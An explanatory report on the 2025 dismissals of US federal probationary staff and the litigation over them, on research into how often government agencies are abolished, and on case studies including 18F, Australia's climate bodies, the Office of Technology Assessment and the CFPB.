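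Alsup's order instead dealt mainly with the false reason for the dismissals. By 14 November, agencies had to correct personnel files and send each person a letter stating, "You were not terminated on the basis of your personal performance." Agencies could not tell other employers that they had dismissed the person for poor performance. If an agency had dismissed someone twice, it could not backdate the second dismissal to the first. An agency could skip these steps for someone only if it documented under oath that it had assessed that person's performance or fitness. Alsup also barred OPM from ordering further dismissals at other agencies, except in suitability cases.

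A corrected file can help a dismissed employee get another job, including one in government, but it doesn't restore the agency's capacity. To replace a dismissed specialist, the agency has to recruit and train someone new, which it can do only if it still has the position and permission to fill it.

Delay only partly explains this outcome, since Alsup ordered reinstatement within a month of the dismissals and the Supreme Court then stopped it. The agencies' attitude also mattered. The NSF restored its staff quickly because a court had lifted an instruction the agency had never wanted to follow. An agency whose head wants the staff gone can comply with a reinstatement order by paying them to stay at home. Even if those employees return to work, they are still on probation, so the agency can dismiss them again under its own authority.

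The layoffs during the 43-day government shutdown in late 2025 ended differently. Seven agencies sent RIF notices to about 4,200 people. A federal judge blocked the layoffs, and those who had already lost their jobs got them back, according to Common Dreams' *'Working People Won'*. Congress also included a reversal in the act that ended the shutdown. In a settlement in September 2026, the administration agreed to withdraw its guidance authorising shutdown layoffs. The RIF notice period probably helped, because it gives a court time to act while most people are still on the payroll. Many of the February dismissals, by contrast, took effect at once. OPM advised removing people immediately, though it allowed up to four weeks of paid leave.

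### Effects on services

There is much less evidence about how the dismissals affected services than about how they affected jobs. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which runs the weather service, dismissed about 650 probationers. Lawmakers and former staff warned that this could disrupt storm alerts and hurricane tracking, but their warnings don't measure any actual disruption. The NTSB's list of assignments gives a better idea of what a small agency could lose, since nearly all its newest staff were working on major accidents, but OPM exempted them from dismissal, so the agency did not lose them.

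It would be hard to isolate the effect of these dismissals on services. They equal about 7% of the year's departures, and agencies were also losing experienced people through deferred resignation. A longer queue at a tax office in 2026 could result from any of these departures. The lack of a measured effect is therefore weak evidence that services did not suffer.

### The appeals still open

The government is still contesting Alsup's ruling in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. A panel of that court heard the appeals against his earlier temporary orders in August 2025, and two of its three judges suggested that employees should challenge the agencies that had dismissed them, not OPM. One compared OPM to an Instagram influencer who calls for someone's dismissal, according to Nextgov's *The Trump administration is considering notifying probationary employees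 they were fired for cause* (2025). After the final judgment, the unions asked the court to drop those appeals as moot (AFGE, *Appellees' Motion to Dismiss Consolidated Appeals as Moot*, 2025).

On 28 August 2026 the government urged the Ninth Circuit to reverse the finding that OPM had acted unlawfully. It argued that OPM had stayed within its statutory powers, that Alsup had lacked jurisdiction and that the workers were "simply out of luck", as Atkins (2026) reported for Law360. The court does not appear to have ruled by early October. Even if the unions win the appeal, the judgment will not return anyone to work.

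Another group of former probationers is asking the Federal Circuit to let the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) hear their claims. The group includes people dismissed from the Interior Department, which fired about 1,700 probationers, and from Homeland Security, which fired 313. The MSPB had ruled that it lacked jurisdiction because the dismissals were not reductions in force (Doubleday, 2026, *Fired DHS, Interior probationary workers challenge MSPB ruling*). Its administrative judge reasoned that the agencies had cut headcount without targeting positions.

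In their brief of 7 July 2026, the employees' lawyers at Gupta Wessler argue that the dismissals were reductions in force (RIFs). They point out that Congress has used "reduction in force" and "reduction in personnel" interchangeably for more than a century. They also argue that an agency cannot escape review by failing to follow RIF procedures.

The facts in Alsup's ruling give this argument some support. OPM told agencies to sort people largely by how critical their roles were, and the Justice Department offered to cut staff by other means when it asked for its exemption. But an agency can dismiss an employee without abolishing the position. If the Federal Circuit requires proof that the agencies abolished positions, the employees may lose even though the stated reason for their dismissal was false. If they win, the MSPB must still decide whether the agencies broke the RIF rules, and the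 dismissals were already twenty months old by October 2026.

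## Are young agencies more likely to be abolished?

Many of the probationers dismissed in 2025 worked for old departments, so their dismissals are weak evidence about whether young agencies are more likely to be abolished than old ones. Political scientists have studied that question by tracking hundreds of agencies from their creation to their abolition. Their main measure is the hazard rate, the chance that a government abolishes an agency in a given year if the agency has survived until then.

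### Two opposite predictions

In *Inside Bureaucracy* (1967), the economist Anthony Downs argued that the older an agency is, the less likely it is to die. An agency needs people who will defend its budget, and it takes years to build ties with the groups it serves and with friendly legislators. The political scientist Theodore Lowi agreed in *The End of Liberalism* (1979) that "the longer agencies survive, the more likely they are to continue to survive." On this view, an agency's risk of being abolished is highest just after its creation and falls after that.

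Other theorists start with the politicians who create the agency. Terry Moe argued in 1989 that politicians insulate new agencies from their successors because they expect to lose power eventually. If this works, an agency should be safest at birth, while its founding coalition still holds office, and the risk of abolition should rise as members of that coalition retire or lose their seats. Carpenter and Lewis (2004), in *Political Learning from Rare Events*, derived this prediction from the theory and tested it against Downs's. They also suggested that both could be partly right, with the risk rising as the founders leave and falling once the agency has found new defenders.

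Downs's argument probably fits an agency that pays benefits better than one that regulates. Farmers who receive a subsidy know which office sends it. The firms a safety regulator restricts notice its work at once, but the people it protects may never realize it has helped them.

### A sample of survivors

For years, the best evidence suggested that agencies of any age were rarely abolished. In *Are Government Organizations Immortal?* (1976), Herbert Kaufman studied a sample of 421 US agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973 and found that the government had terminated only 27 of them, or 6%.

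Lewis (2002) pointed out in *The Politics of Agency Termination* that Kaufman's sample favours survivors. Kaufman counted agencies that existed in 1923 or 1973, so he missed any that were founded after 1923 and closed before 1973. The missing agencies are mainly those that died young, which makes the sample especially unsuitable for testing whether young agencies are more likely to be abolished. Kaufman also covered only the executive departments, and Lewis cites research suggesting that regulators inside a department face less difficulty than independent commissions.

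### What happened to 426 agencies

Lewis avoided the problem by following agencies from their creation. He used the *United States Government Manual*, an official directory with an appendix of terminated agencies, to list 426 agencies created between 1946 and 1997, ranging from cabinet departments to large offices. He left out advisory commissions, research institutions, bodies shared with other countries and offices too small for the manual.

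An agency counted as terminated if the government abolished it along with all its functions. It also counted if its name, location and functions all changed, even if some of its staff and work continued elsewhere. Just renaming an agency, or moving it whole into a larger one, did not count.

By the end of 1997, 251 of the 426 agencies had been terminated. Lewis reports this as 62%, but 251 of 426 is 59%. Either way, termination was far more common than in Kaufman's sample.

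To find out which agencies died, Lewis used a Cox proportional hazards model. Whenever an agency dies, the model compares it with all the other agencies that reached the same age. It then estimates whether the dying agencies were more likely to face a particular condition, such as a president from the party that had opposed them. The method can also use agencies that were still alive in 1997, without any guess about how much longer they would last. The hazard rate at age t is:

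h(t) = h₀(t) × exp(b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + …)

Here h₀(t) is the baseline risk at that age. Each x stands for a condition and usually equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if not. Each b is the estimated effect of that condition, and exp(b) is the number by which the condition multiplies the risk. The table below converts some of Lewis's estimates this way.

| Condition | Estimate (b) | Risk multiplied by |
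|---|---|---|
| President's party differs from the one at the agency's creation | 0.52 | 1.7 |
| House majority differs from the one at creation | 0.26 | 1.3 (weak evidence) |
| One party holds both the presidency and Congress | 0.67 | 2.0 |
| Republican president | 0.38 | 1.5 |
| Country at war | 0.96 | 2.6 |
| Agency designed to be temporary | 1.30 | 3.7 |
| Agency created by statute | −0.73 | 0.5 |
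| Agency has its own line in the budget | −0.14 | 0.9 (no clear effect) |

An agency's hazard rate of termination is about 67% higher when the president is from a different party than the president in office at its creation. Unified government, in which one party holds the presidency and Congress, roughly doubles the rate. Lewis's explanation is that an agency's defenders are more likely to control at least one branch under divided government. Agencies created by statute face roughly half the risk of those created by other means. The effect of war reflects the freedom Congress has given presidents to reorganize the government during conflicts, so many wartime terminations were probably not attacks on the agency.

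The risk of abolition is greatest when an agency created under one party's unified government comes under the unified government of the other. Lewis reports that this change raises the hazard rate by 236%, to 3.4 times its previous level. He seems to have added the separate percentage increases, but effects in a Cox model multiply. Multiplying his published estimates gives a risk 4.9 times as high as under a divided government in which the founding party still holds the presidency and the House, and 2.8 times as high as under unified government by the founding party.

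The extra effect of a complete change is also less certain than the effect of an unfriendly president. It held when Lewis removed temporary agencies and when he replaced party labels with measures of politicians' policy views, but it was not statistically significant when he limited the analysis to the 247 agencies for which he had budget figures.

The study did not test whether insulated agencies last longer, which Lewis (2004) examined in *The Adverse Consequences of the Politics of Agency Design for Presidential Management*. It also did not show whether young agencies are more likely to be abolished. It used a Cox model, which compares agencies of the same age and so can measure the effect of an unfriendly president without estimating how the baseline risk of abolition changes with age.

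### Survival over one presidential term

A rough calculation shows what these rates could mean over four years. Lewis's main analysis covers 251 terminations in 6,477 agency-years, where one agency-year is one agency observed for one year. That is an average risk of 3.9% a year. An agency facing this risk every year has an 85% chance of surviving four years:

(1 − 0.039)⁴ ≈ 0.85

If a complete change of party control raises the risk by 236%, it becomes 13% a year, and the chance of surviving four years falls to 57%:

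(1 − 0.039 × 3.36)⁴ ≈ 0.57

The chance of survival is about 63% with the multiplier of 2.8 and about 43% with 4.9. All of these estimates assume unified government lasts the full four years. If a midterm election returned the risk to its average after two years, the chance of survival would be about 70%.

The calculation probably overstates the risk to a permanent agency with its own statute. The 3.9% average includes temporary agencies, wartime reorganisations, agencies that a president or secretary could close alone, and many years in which an agency already faced an unfriendly president. Lewis also estimated that, in peacetime, a complete change of party control made a permanent statutory agency about 20% less likely to survive ten years. The simple calculation would give a much larger difference over the same period.

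### Why the risk might rise before it falls

Carpenter and Lewis studied how an agency's age affects its risk of abolition, using a mathematical model of a politician who has created an agency and is not sure how well it will turn out. The agency may fail at its task, or it may "defect", meaning it acts against the politician's wishes. The politician rarely sees either. Most of an agency's daily work never reaches the news, and the news that does appear is usually bad.

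The model treats failures and defections as Poisson processes, in which events occur at random but at a steady average rate. The politician knows the rate for a typical agency but has to learn the rate for this one by watching. Let Z(t) be the total cost of the failures and defections seen by time t, and λ the cost per year that a typical agency imposes. If the count starts at zero, the agency's record compared with a typical one is:

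S(t) = Z(t) − λt

The politician does best to terminate the agency the first time S(t) passes a fixed threshold. This threshold is higher than the cost of closing the agency because closure is practically irreversible and the politician can learn more by waiting.

In an invented example, suppose a typical agency fails once every two years, each failure adds 1 point to an agency's score, and the barrier is 3 points. A new agency that fails in its first month has a score of about 1 and survives. An agency that fails twice a year gains 1.5 points a year on average, after subtracting the typical failure rate, and reaches the barrier after about two years. An agency that fails only once every four years loses a quarter of a point a year on average, so its score is about −2 after eight years. It would then take five failures in quick succession to reach the barrier.

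The model therefore predicts a hazard rate that starts at zero, rises to a peak and then declines. At first, agencies have not had time to accumulate enough failures. Later, most of the worst agencies are gone, and the survivors have records good enough to withstand a scandal. The prediction contradicts both Downs, who expected the risk to fall from the start, and the design theorists, whose argument implies that it keeps rising.

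### How strong is the evidence for a peak?

Carpenter and Lewis tested the model on an updated version of the 1946–1997 data. They removed agencies meant to be temporary, two courts and a few other entries, which left 398 agencies and 227 terminations. On a simple graph, the hazard rate starts low, peaks at about five years and then falls unevenly. It rises again at 28 years, but few agencies were left by then, so a handful of closures could produce that rise.

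They then fitted a log-logistic model, in which one shape parameter determines whether the risk falls steadily or rises and then falls. A value above 1 would mean a steady fall, which would support Downs, and a value below 1 would mean a rise and then a fall. The estimate was 0.74, clearly below 1, with a standard error of 0.05. They also used a more flexible model to reject a risk that is constant, only rises or only falls. The analysis controlled for changes of party control, so the first hostile election alone does not explain the peak.

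Another test estimated the risk separately for each of an agency's first 20 years, without assuming that it followed any particular curve. With the other factors held constant, an agency in its first year had about the same odds of termination as one more than 20 years old. Compared with that older group, the odds were about twice as high in the second year and 1.9 times as high in the fifth, though the estimates were too imprecise to show which of those two years was riskier. By the ninth and tenth years, the odds were about a fifth lower than in the older group.

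These yearly estimates are less regular than the fitted curves. The odds of abolition in years 18 and 19 are about as high as in year two. The evidence for the early rise also depends heavily on the low odds in the first year, and the difference between year one and year five is barely significant at the 10% level. The timing of the peak is also uncertain. Carpenter and Lewis give five years in their abstract and twelve in their conclusion, while their fitted curves peak somewhere between the two.

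The data are therefore strong evidence that the risk of abolition does not rise throughout an agency's life. They are weaker evidence against Downs, who expected something close to a risk that is high from the second year and tends to fall later. An agency founded in mid-2027 would be in its second year at the January 2029 inauguration, so it would be past the first year, when agencies appear to be safe.

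A peak would not prove that politicians learn from failures either, because Carpenter and Lewis acknowledge that the same pattern would appear if a founding coalition slowly dissolved and new alliances with clients then formed. Their theory also implies that terminations should come soon after visible scandals, but they did not test this, which would require a record of scandals and hearings for every agency.

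### Deficits and divided government

Carpenter and Lewis found that agencies were at greater risk of abolition when the federal budget balance was higher. A balance $100 billion higher, in 1995 dollars, was associated with a hazard rate roughly 50% higher. This is the opposite of what we would expect if politicians closed agencies, young or old, to save money, as they usually say they do.

Some argue that closing an agency costs money at first, because the government has to pay severance, move staff and often offer other spending to win over the agency's supporters. The government also usually keeps the agency's duties and has to pay someone else to perform them. Hazel O'Leary, the energy secretary, made this argument to Congress in 1996, when Republicans wanted to abolish her department. She said that most of its programmes would continue anyway.

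The finding about deficits is fragile. When Carpenter and Lewis accounted for the number of new agencies created each year, the effect shrank to about a quarter of its size and was no longer significant in the Cox model. Governments with money to spend may create large new agencies and fold several small ones into them. In that case, the small agencies would be abolished for reasons that have little to do with the cost of closing them.

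Agencies also had a hazard rate of abolition more than 60% higher under unified government than under divided government. This result, too, lost statistical significance when Carpenter and Lewis replaced party labels with measures of policy views.

### Britain has fewer vetoes but no clear partisan effect

If changes in party control endanger American agencies, they should endanger British ones more, because no separately elected president can block a government with a majority in the House of Commons. Greasley and Hanretty (2016), in *Credibility and Agency Termination Under Parliamentarism*, tested this on 723 bodies that worked at arm's length from ministers between 1985 and 2008.

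Greasley and Hanretty found 420 terminations in 5,713 British agency-years, or 7.4% a year, nearly twice the American rate. The two rates are not directly comparable, because Greasley and Hanretty counted mergers and splits as terminations and included advisory bodies, which Lewis left out. Advisory bodies account for almost half of the British agency-years, and they often have few staff and no budget of their own.

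The political distance between the current government and the one that had created a body made almost no difference to the body's risk of being abolished. The best estimate was a 0.1% increase in risk for each standard deviation of distance, and the data were compatible with anything from about 11% less risk to 12% more. But at average levels of public debt, bodies were more likely to be abolished under governments further to the right, whichever government had created them.

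Greasley and Hanretty suggest several reasons. Parties may spare each other's agencies because they expect to lose power one day and fear retaliation. British agencies may also follow a new government's wishes closely enough to make abolition pointless. Or British governments may not build their own preferences into agencies. A serious weakness of the test is that power passed from one party to another only once between 1985 and 2008, when Labour defeated the Conservatives in 1997. The other differences in political distance come from changes within a party's time in office, such as a shift to the right under Margaret Thatcher.

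A body's purpose made more difference. Regulators had about half the abolition risk of bodies set up to represent consumers or other groups. Greasley and Hanretty had expected this, because abolishing a regulator can make investors doubt the government's other promises. But they could not show that regulators were safer than bodies created to provide expert advice or impartial decisions.

They also used a Cox model, so their analysis offers only indirect evidence about age. Public corporations were at high risk in their first five years, but this group included electricity companies that the government had set up to sell. Eastern Electricity was publicly owned for one year before the government sold it as planned. High public debt raised the risk for bodies between their third and seventh years, but lowered it for younger and older ones. This somewhat supports the idea that agencies are at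 greater risk in their early middle years than in their first, though only when debt is high.

*The Politics of Agency Death* (James, Petrovsky and colleagues, 2015) reached a different conclusion about politics in a study of British executive agencies, which deliver services for departments and which Greasley and Hanretty had excluded. Using data from 1989 to 2012, it found that ministers tried to make their mark by abolishing agencies that earlier ministers had created, especially agencies that attracted a lot of media attention. A reshuffle can bring in a new minister without a change of party, so a young agency may face this danger well before the next election.

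Agencies that missed their performance targets were no more likely to be abolished, and their replacements performed no better. This is evidence against the theory that politicians close agencies after learning that they work badly, but it does not refute it, because an agency can meet its targets and still have a scandal that badly damages a minister. James and colleagues also found that agencies less dependent on budget appropriations had some protection from abolition.

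### What the counts leave out

The American data stop in 1997, so they do not cover the seven presidential terms that have begun since or the methods used in 2025. They are still useful for comparing agencies with each other, but they are a weak basis for predicting how many will survive a particular president.

The counts also treat many reorganisations as terminations. Carpenter and Lewis mention that the creation of the Drug Enforcement Administration ended four law enforcement agencies. All four could count as terminated, although the government was strengthening its work against drugs. For an employee or a regulated firm, such a merger may matter much less than a closure. If young agencies are merged more often than old ones, the counts will exaggerate how much more likely young agencies are to be abolished.

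Hollowing out creates the opposite error, because an agency that loses staff or responsibilities still counts as alive. Carpenter and Lewis deliberately left hollowing out aside, partly because they considered it rare and partly because it often came before a formal termination. Under Lewis's method, the US Agency for International Development would still count as alive after its 2025 staff cuts, until the manual listed it as terminated. Britain's Food Standards Agency would also count as having survived the 2010 change of government, although it lost its responsibility for food labelling.

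This omission probably hides more of the risk to young agencies than to old ones, because a hostile government has less need to abolish an agency whose staff are mostly on probation.

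## Does being created by statute protect an agency?

In Lewis's data, agencies created by statute faced about half the termination risk of other agencies, but the statute may not explain the whole difference. Congress passes such a statute only when enough of its members want the agency, and some of them may still be in office to defend it later. In *Agencies by Presidential Design* (2002), William Howell and David Lewis studied 425 US agencies established between 1946 and 1995 and found that presidents created more agencies by executive action when Congress had difficulty legislating. Agencies created this way also had fewer features that limit presidential control, such as a multi-member board or fixed terms for their leaders.

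An agency a president creates alone may never have had majority support in Congress, and the next president inherits all the control its creator kept. Survival rates can't easily separate the effects of these weaknesses from the effect of lacking a statute. Individual cases help because they show what opponents had to do to get rid of each agency.

| Body | Legal basis | Source of money | What its opponents did | Result |
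|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18F (US) | Decision by an agency head | Fees from client agencies | Sent layoff notices in 2025 | Closed overnight |
| Climate Commission (Australia) | Government decision | Departmental budget | Announced its closure in 2013 | Closed at once |
| Climate Change Authority (Australia) | Statute | Annual budget | Proposed repeal, then cut its budget | Survived with few staff |
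| Clean Energy Finance Corporation (Australia) | Statute | A$10 billion set aside by its act | Proposed repeal twice, then changed its investment rules | Survived and kept lending |
| Office of Technology Assessment (US) | Statute | Annual appropriation | Stopped its funding in 1995 | Closed, with its act still in force |

### 18F before 2025

18F was a team of engineers, designers and procurement specialists that helped federal agencies build and buy software. The head of the General Services Administration (GSA), which manages federal buildings and purchasing, announced the team in March 2014, and Congress never voted on it. Presidential Innovation Fellows, technologists on temporary government postings, founded it, according to Federal News Network's *After rocky history, GSA shuts down 18F office*.

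18F had no appropriation of its own either. GSA paid its costs from the Acquisition Services Fund, and client agencies paid for its work. By February 2025 it was charging them $250 an hour, according to *Appeal of Terminations and Request for Processing as Class Appeal* (2025), which former 18F staff filed after the closure. A team funded this way can cover its costs if it bills enough hours.

In its first years 18F billed too little to cover its costs, and by June 2016 it had lost more than $31 million. GSA's Office of Inspector General (OIG), the agency's internal watchdog, had begun investigating in December 2015 after several senior officials raised concerns about 18F's management. GSA OIG's *Evaluation of 18F* (2016) examined whether the team's business model met the fund's requirements and how it billed clients. It attributed the losses to inaccurate financial projections, extra hiring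 and staff time spent on unbillable work. Federal News Network reported that 18F's managers had also ignored advice from GSA's chief financial officer about repaying the money that launched the team.

The GSA inspector general (GSA OIG) then published *Evaluation of 18F's Information Technology Security Compliance* (2017). According to GSA OIG's *Semiannual Report to the Congress* (2017), 18F had "routinely disregarded and circumvented" basic security policies. GSA also investigated the finances of Technology Transformation Services (TTS), the division that housed 18F. It concluded that TTS could properly use the fund, but that TTS's leaders had committed "gross mismanagement" and broken the law governing services one agency provides to another.

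18F began submitting its remedies in February 2017. GSA's *18F Corrective Action Plan* lists a policy for reviewing internal projects and tighter control of timekeeping. 18F's reputation had partly recovered by its tenth anniversary in 2024, when GSA credited it with 455 projects for 34 agencies, the White House and Congress. 18F had helped the Internal Revenue Service build Direct File, a free system for filing tax returns, which expanded from 12 states in 2024 to 25 in 2025. It had suffered another setback in 2023 over Login.gov, the government's sign-in service. Federal News Network says 18F lied to agencies about the service's security, although the inspector general, in the title of the report, blamed GSA as a whole for misleading customers.

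The case for closing 18F on its record was probably strongest in early 2017, when it was three years old, had lost a great deal of money and had just failed a security review. It had no statute then either, so the first Trump administration could have closed it without a vote, but it left 18F open. The survival of a unit without a statute therefore also depends on whether the government wants to close it.

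### Closed overnight

Nextgov/FCW's *GSA eliminates 18F* reports that Elon Musk wrote on 1 February 2025, a month before 18F was eliminated, that it had been "deleted". He was reposting an account that called it a "far left government computer office" and pointed to Direct File. Ten days later Trump signed Executive Order 14210, which prioritized offices whose functions no law required for layoffs. The order also listed diversity initiatives as a priority for layoffs (Federal Register, 2025). 18F staff had been prominent in a Diversity Guild at GSA, which the agency's acting head had shut down in January.

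At about 1 am on Saturday 1 March, Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer who now ran TTS, told staff by email that GSA had identified 18F as "non-critical". He wrote that the decision came with "explicit direction from the top levels of leadership" in both the administration and GSA. The staff appear to have lost access to their government email immediately, according to FedScoop's *GSA shutters 18F, possibly leaving agencies in the lurch*. Their layoff notices, dated 28 February, gave them 60 more days on the payroll, which they spent on leave. Federal News Network put the number affected at about 85, and Nextgov/FCW at about 90.

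Shedd cited the February order, another order closing a training institute for senior officials, and a GSA memo on cutting "non-essential consulting". GSA was under pressure to save money and had told its managers to halve spending. An administration that wants fewer advisers could reasonably start with a consultancy that no law requires. But GSA defined non-essential consulting as contracts that produced only reports, research, coaching or similar output, and 18F also built working software.

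The saving is also uncertain. Other agencies paid 18F's fees from public money, so closing it saved the government money only if those agencies did not buy the same work elsewhere at a similar price. Former staff claim that demand far exceeded their capacity and that they left behind tens of millions of dollars' worth of agreed work, but even they say only that the work "mostly paid for itself".

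The order gave GSA a convenient reason to close 18F, but Musk had declared 18F finished before Trump signed it. The lack of a statute therefore better explains why GSA could close 18F so easily than why the administration chose to. The fees offered little protection because GSA's leaders, not 18F's, controlled the fund.

Trump kept the US Digital Service, a White House technology team founded in the same year, but renamed it the United States DOGE Service and gave it a new mission by executive order. Many of its original staff lost their jobs or resigned in protest. Because no statute defined its task, a later president could change its purpose without abolishing it.

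### What the former staff can win

Length of service could not protect anyone at 18F from the layoff. GSA made 18F its own competitive area and abolished every post in it, so it did not have to rank anyone. When staff asked for the ranking, GSA's layoff team replied in April that it had used "liquidation provisions". The former staff say that everyone in their appeal had more than a year of continuous service, and that GSA had already dismissed the team's probationary employees. Managers had moved 16 people to other GSA jobs before the layoff.

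On 28 May 2025 five former employees appealed to the Merit Systems Protection Board (MSPB) on behalf of about 80 others. They argue that GSA gave no valid reason for the reduction in force (RIF), that it drew the competitive area too narrowly, and that Musk, DOGE and the White House made a decision that belonged to GSA. Shedd's email partly supports the last claim, although he also attributed the decision to GSA's leaders.

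The appellants also allege that the administration retaliated against 18F staff for their supposed politics and for objecting to the closure of the Diversity Guild and to demands by Shedd and DOGE for access to sensitive systems. GSA says it followed its own policies and those of the Office of Personnel Management (OPM).

The 18F employees' most useful evidence is probably that GSA advertised similar jobs within about 30 days of the notices. The MSPB held in *Losure v. Interstate Commerce Commission* (1980) that an agency may reorganise but may not use a reorganisation as cover for removing particular people. In *Rosen* (1984), the board rejected the same commission's claim that it lacked work, because the commission was creating posts in the employee's division during the layoffs. The comparison with 18F depends on how closely the advertised jobs matched the abolished ones, which the board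 would have to determine.

The appeal was still before the MSPB on 1 March 2026, according to an anniversary statement by the former staff, who still publish as 18F (2026). In July 2026, Government Executive reported that the board had just stopped calling itself independent. The appeal will stay with the board because OPM is taking over only newer cases.

The former staff want their jobs back with full back pay. Even if they win both, GSA would not have to reopen 18F or keep them together as a team, because employment law protects only the employees and 18F had no statute that could have protected the unit.

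In December 2025 OPM launched the US Tech Force to recruit about 1,000 technologists, many with skills similar to those of 18F's staff, mostly for two-year terms. The former staff cite this hiring drive as evidence that efficiency was never the motive for closing 18F. It shows that the government still needed technologists, which weakens the "non-critical" label. But it doesn't prove the claim about motive, because the administration might sincerely have preferred new recruits inside each agency to a central consultancy that it distrusted. Either way, it had to pay to recruit and train people after dismissing a working team.

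### Australia's climate bodies after 2013

18F had no statute, so its closure doesn't show whether one would have protected it. Australia offers a closer comparison, because a new government there tried to abolish several climate bodies at once, and they had different legal foundations. The Labor government had created them all before the Liberal-National Coalition, which was led by Tony Abbott and opposed Labor's climate policies, won the election of 7 September 2013.

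The Climate Commission, founded in 2011 to explain climate science to the public, was not created by statute. Abbott's government took office on 18 September, and the next day Greg Hunt, the environment minister, told the chief commissioner, Tim Flannery, that it was closing. Hunt said this would save A$580,000 that financial year and up to A$1.6 million a year after that. Within a week the former commissioners had reopened as the Climate Council, a nonprofit funded by donations, which continued the public information work without an official role.

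The Clean Energy Finance Corporation (CEFC), which lends to and invests in renewable energy and energy-efficiency projects, was a much larger target. Its founding act of 2012 provided A$10 billion in five yearly credits of A$2 billion, starting on 1 July 2013. Parliament did not have to approve each credit, so the money would keep arriving unless a new act stopped it. The new government wanted the CEFC to stop lending immediately, but the corporation kept investing under its act.

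The House of Representatives, where the government had a majority, voted to abolish the CEFC. The Senate rejected the bill in December 2013 and a second version in June 2014. Senators elected in September 2013 did not take their seats until July 2014, so for its first nine months the government faced the same Senate that had passed the CEFC's founding act. Labor and the Greens together held 40 of the 76 seats in that Senate.

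The second rejection allowed Abbott to seek an election for every seat in both chambers. The constitution gives prime ministers this option when the Senate rejects a House bill twice, at least three months apart. Abbott did not use it, perhaps because he could have lost government in an early election.

When the new senators arrived, the Coalition held 33 seats and needed six more votes to pass a bill that Labor and the Greens opposed. Three of the other senators belonged to a party led by Clive Palmer, a mining businessman. Palmer had agreed to help repeal Labor's carbon price but wanted to keep the CEFC. The Senate repealed the carbon price on 17 July 2014 by 39 votes to 32, but the CEFC survived.

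Both the carbon price and the CEFC rested on acts of Parliament, so a statute alone cannot explain why only the CEFC survived. Its act survived at first because the parties that founded it still controlled the Senate, and later because Palmer's small party, which held decisive votes, chose to keep it. If Palmer had chosen otherwise, Parliament could have repealed the act in the CEFC's second year of lending.

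Abbott's ministers then turned to the powers they already had. The act lets ministers set the CEFC's general investment mandate, but they cannot order it to make or refuse a particular investment. In 2015 they raised its target return to four to five percentage points above the rate on five-year government bonds, which made it harder to finance cheap loans for risky projects. They also proposed to stop it from investing in established wind technology and small-scale solar power. Malcolm Turnbull replaced Abbott as prime minister in September 2015, and his government dropped the wind restriction that December. It gave up on abolishing the corporation in March 2016. A later Labor government gave the corporation more than A$20 billion in new capital.

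The CEFC may have outlasted the Climate Commission for reasons other than its statute. Its investments could earn a return, and its borrowers and business partners had a reason to defend it. The commission offered public information, which ministers could say their department would provide. Cost does not explain the outcome, since the commission was by far the cheaper of the two. The commission's one-day closure is still direct evidence of the law's effect, because ministers could not have closed the CEFC that way even if nobody had wished to defend it.

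The Climate Change Authority helps to separate the effect of a statute from the effect of guaranteed funding. It was a statutory body that advised on emissions targets, and it depended on the annual budget. The government failed to get a repeal through the Senate, so the authority survived, but it lost most of its staff over the next few years. Its act kept it open for a later government to rebuild, but it lacked the separate funding that helped the CEFC keep its strength.

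### A statute without money

The 1972 act that created the US Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) only authorised spending, so the office needed a new appropriation every year. The act set up the office to advise Congress on science and technology, under a board of six senators and six representatives drawn equally from the two parties. The office published about 750 studies on subjects ranging from acid rain to missile defence.

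Republicans won both chambers in November 1994 after promising to cut government, and wanted to start with Congress. The OTA cost about $22 million a year, roughly 1% of the legislative branch's budget. Critics argued that its studies often took too long to influence a vote and overlapped with those of other advisers, including the National Academies. Its defenders replied that those bodies did not offer Congress the same mix of technical depth and independence. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, led an attempt to keep a smaller version, but the final spending bill provided only enough money to close it.

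The office shut on 29 September 1995, at the end of the fiscal year. Four days later President Clinton vetoed the spending bill because Congress had put its own budget ahead of other agencies'. The veto could not restore the OTA's funding.

The act remains in force, so Congress could reopen the office with an appropriation and new appointments to its board. It has not done so in 31 years. In 2019 the House Appropriations Committee proposed $6 million to restart it, but House and Senate negotiators dropped the money. By then, GAO, Congress's auditor, had expanded its technology assessment work, which gave members a reason not to pay for a separate office.

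The OTA is an imperfect guide to agencies in the executive branch because Congress was closing part of its own staff. A president and cabinet secretary might fight for a regulator's budget, unless the president wanted the agency gone. The OTA was also more than 20 years old, so cutting off its money closed it even though it had had time to find defenders.

### Who has to win the vote

Opponents of a statutory body need a majority to abolish it, or have to find another route, whereas supporters of a body without a statute need a majority to stop its closure. If a statutory body depends on annual funding, its supporters need a majority each year to renew the money. The CEFC's supporters did not have to win a vote to keep the corporation or its funding.

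The size of this advantage depends on the legislature. A similar act would probably have protected the CEFC less in Britain, which has no elected upper house. In the United States, the 60 votes usually needed to end a Senate debate make a statute harder to repeal, but also harder to pass. Howell and Lewis's findings suggest that a president who needs an agency quickly and faces a deadlocked Congress will often create it by executive action, as several governments have done with their AI institutes. This lets the agency open sooner, but it also lets a later president close it just as quickly.

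A legislature can reduce this risk by passing a founding act later, while a majority still supports the agency. But even if the act sets precise duties and provides separate funding, the executive controls hiring, leadership and daily work. That control let opponents of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cut it back without repealing its act.

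## How was the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau cut back without being repealed?

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has a detailed founding act and its own source of money, the two protections that 18F lacked, and it still exists in December 2026. But since January 2025 it has lost almost 40% of its staff, dropped more than half of its enforcement cases and opened only one new case. Its opponents did most of this from the director's office, and Congress never voted to repeal the founding act.

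### The design of 2010

Congress created the bureau in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, after a financial crisis that reckless mortgage lending helped cause. Seven federal agencies had shared the work of protecting financial consumers, and the act gave the bureau many of their powers, according to GAO's *Consumer Financial Protection Bureau* (2026). The bureau writes rules for products such as mortgages and credit cards, examines lenders to see whether they comply, and can sue those that don't.

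Much of the act is mandatory. The bureau must take complaints through a free phone line and a website, examine large banks periodically, run offices for groups such as military families and older people, and report to Congress twice a year. The bureau can choose whether to sue, and the act sets no minimum number of cases.

The bureau gets its money from the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, instead of from yearly appropriations. The director requests the amount the bureau reasonably needs, and the Federal Reserve must provide it, up to a cap. The original cap was 12% of the Federal Reserve's 2009 operating expenses, adjusted each year for labour costs. A single director runs the bureau for a five-year term, and the 2010 act let the president dismiss the director only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance.

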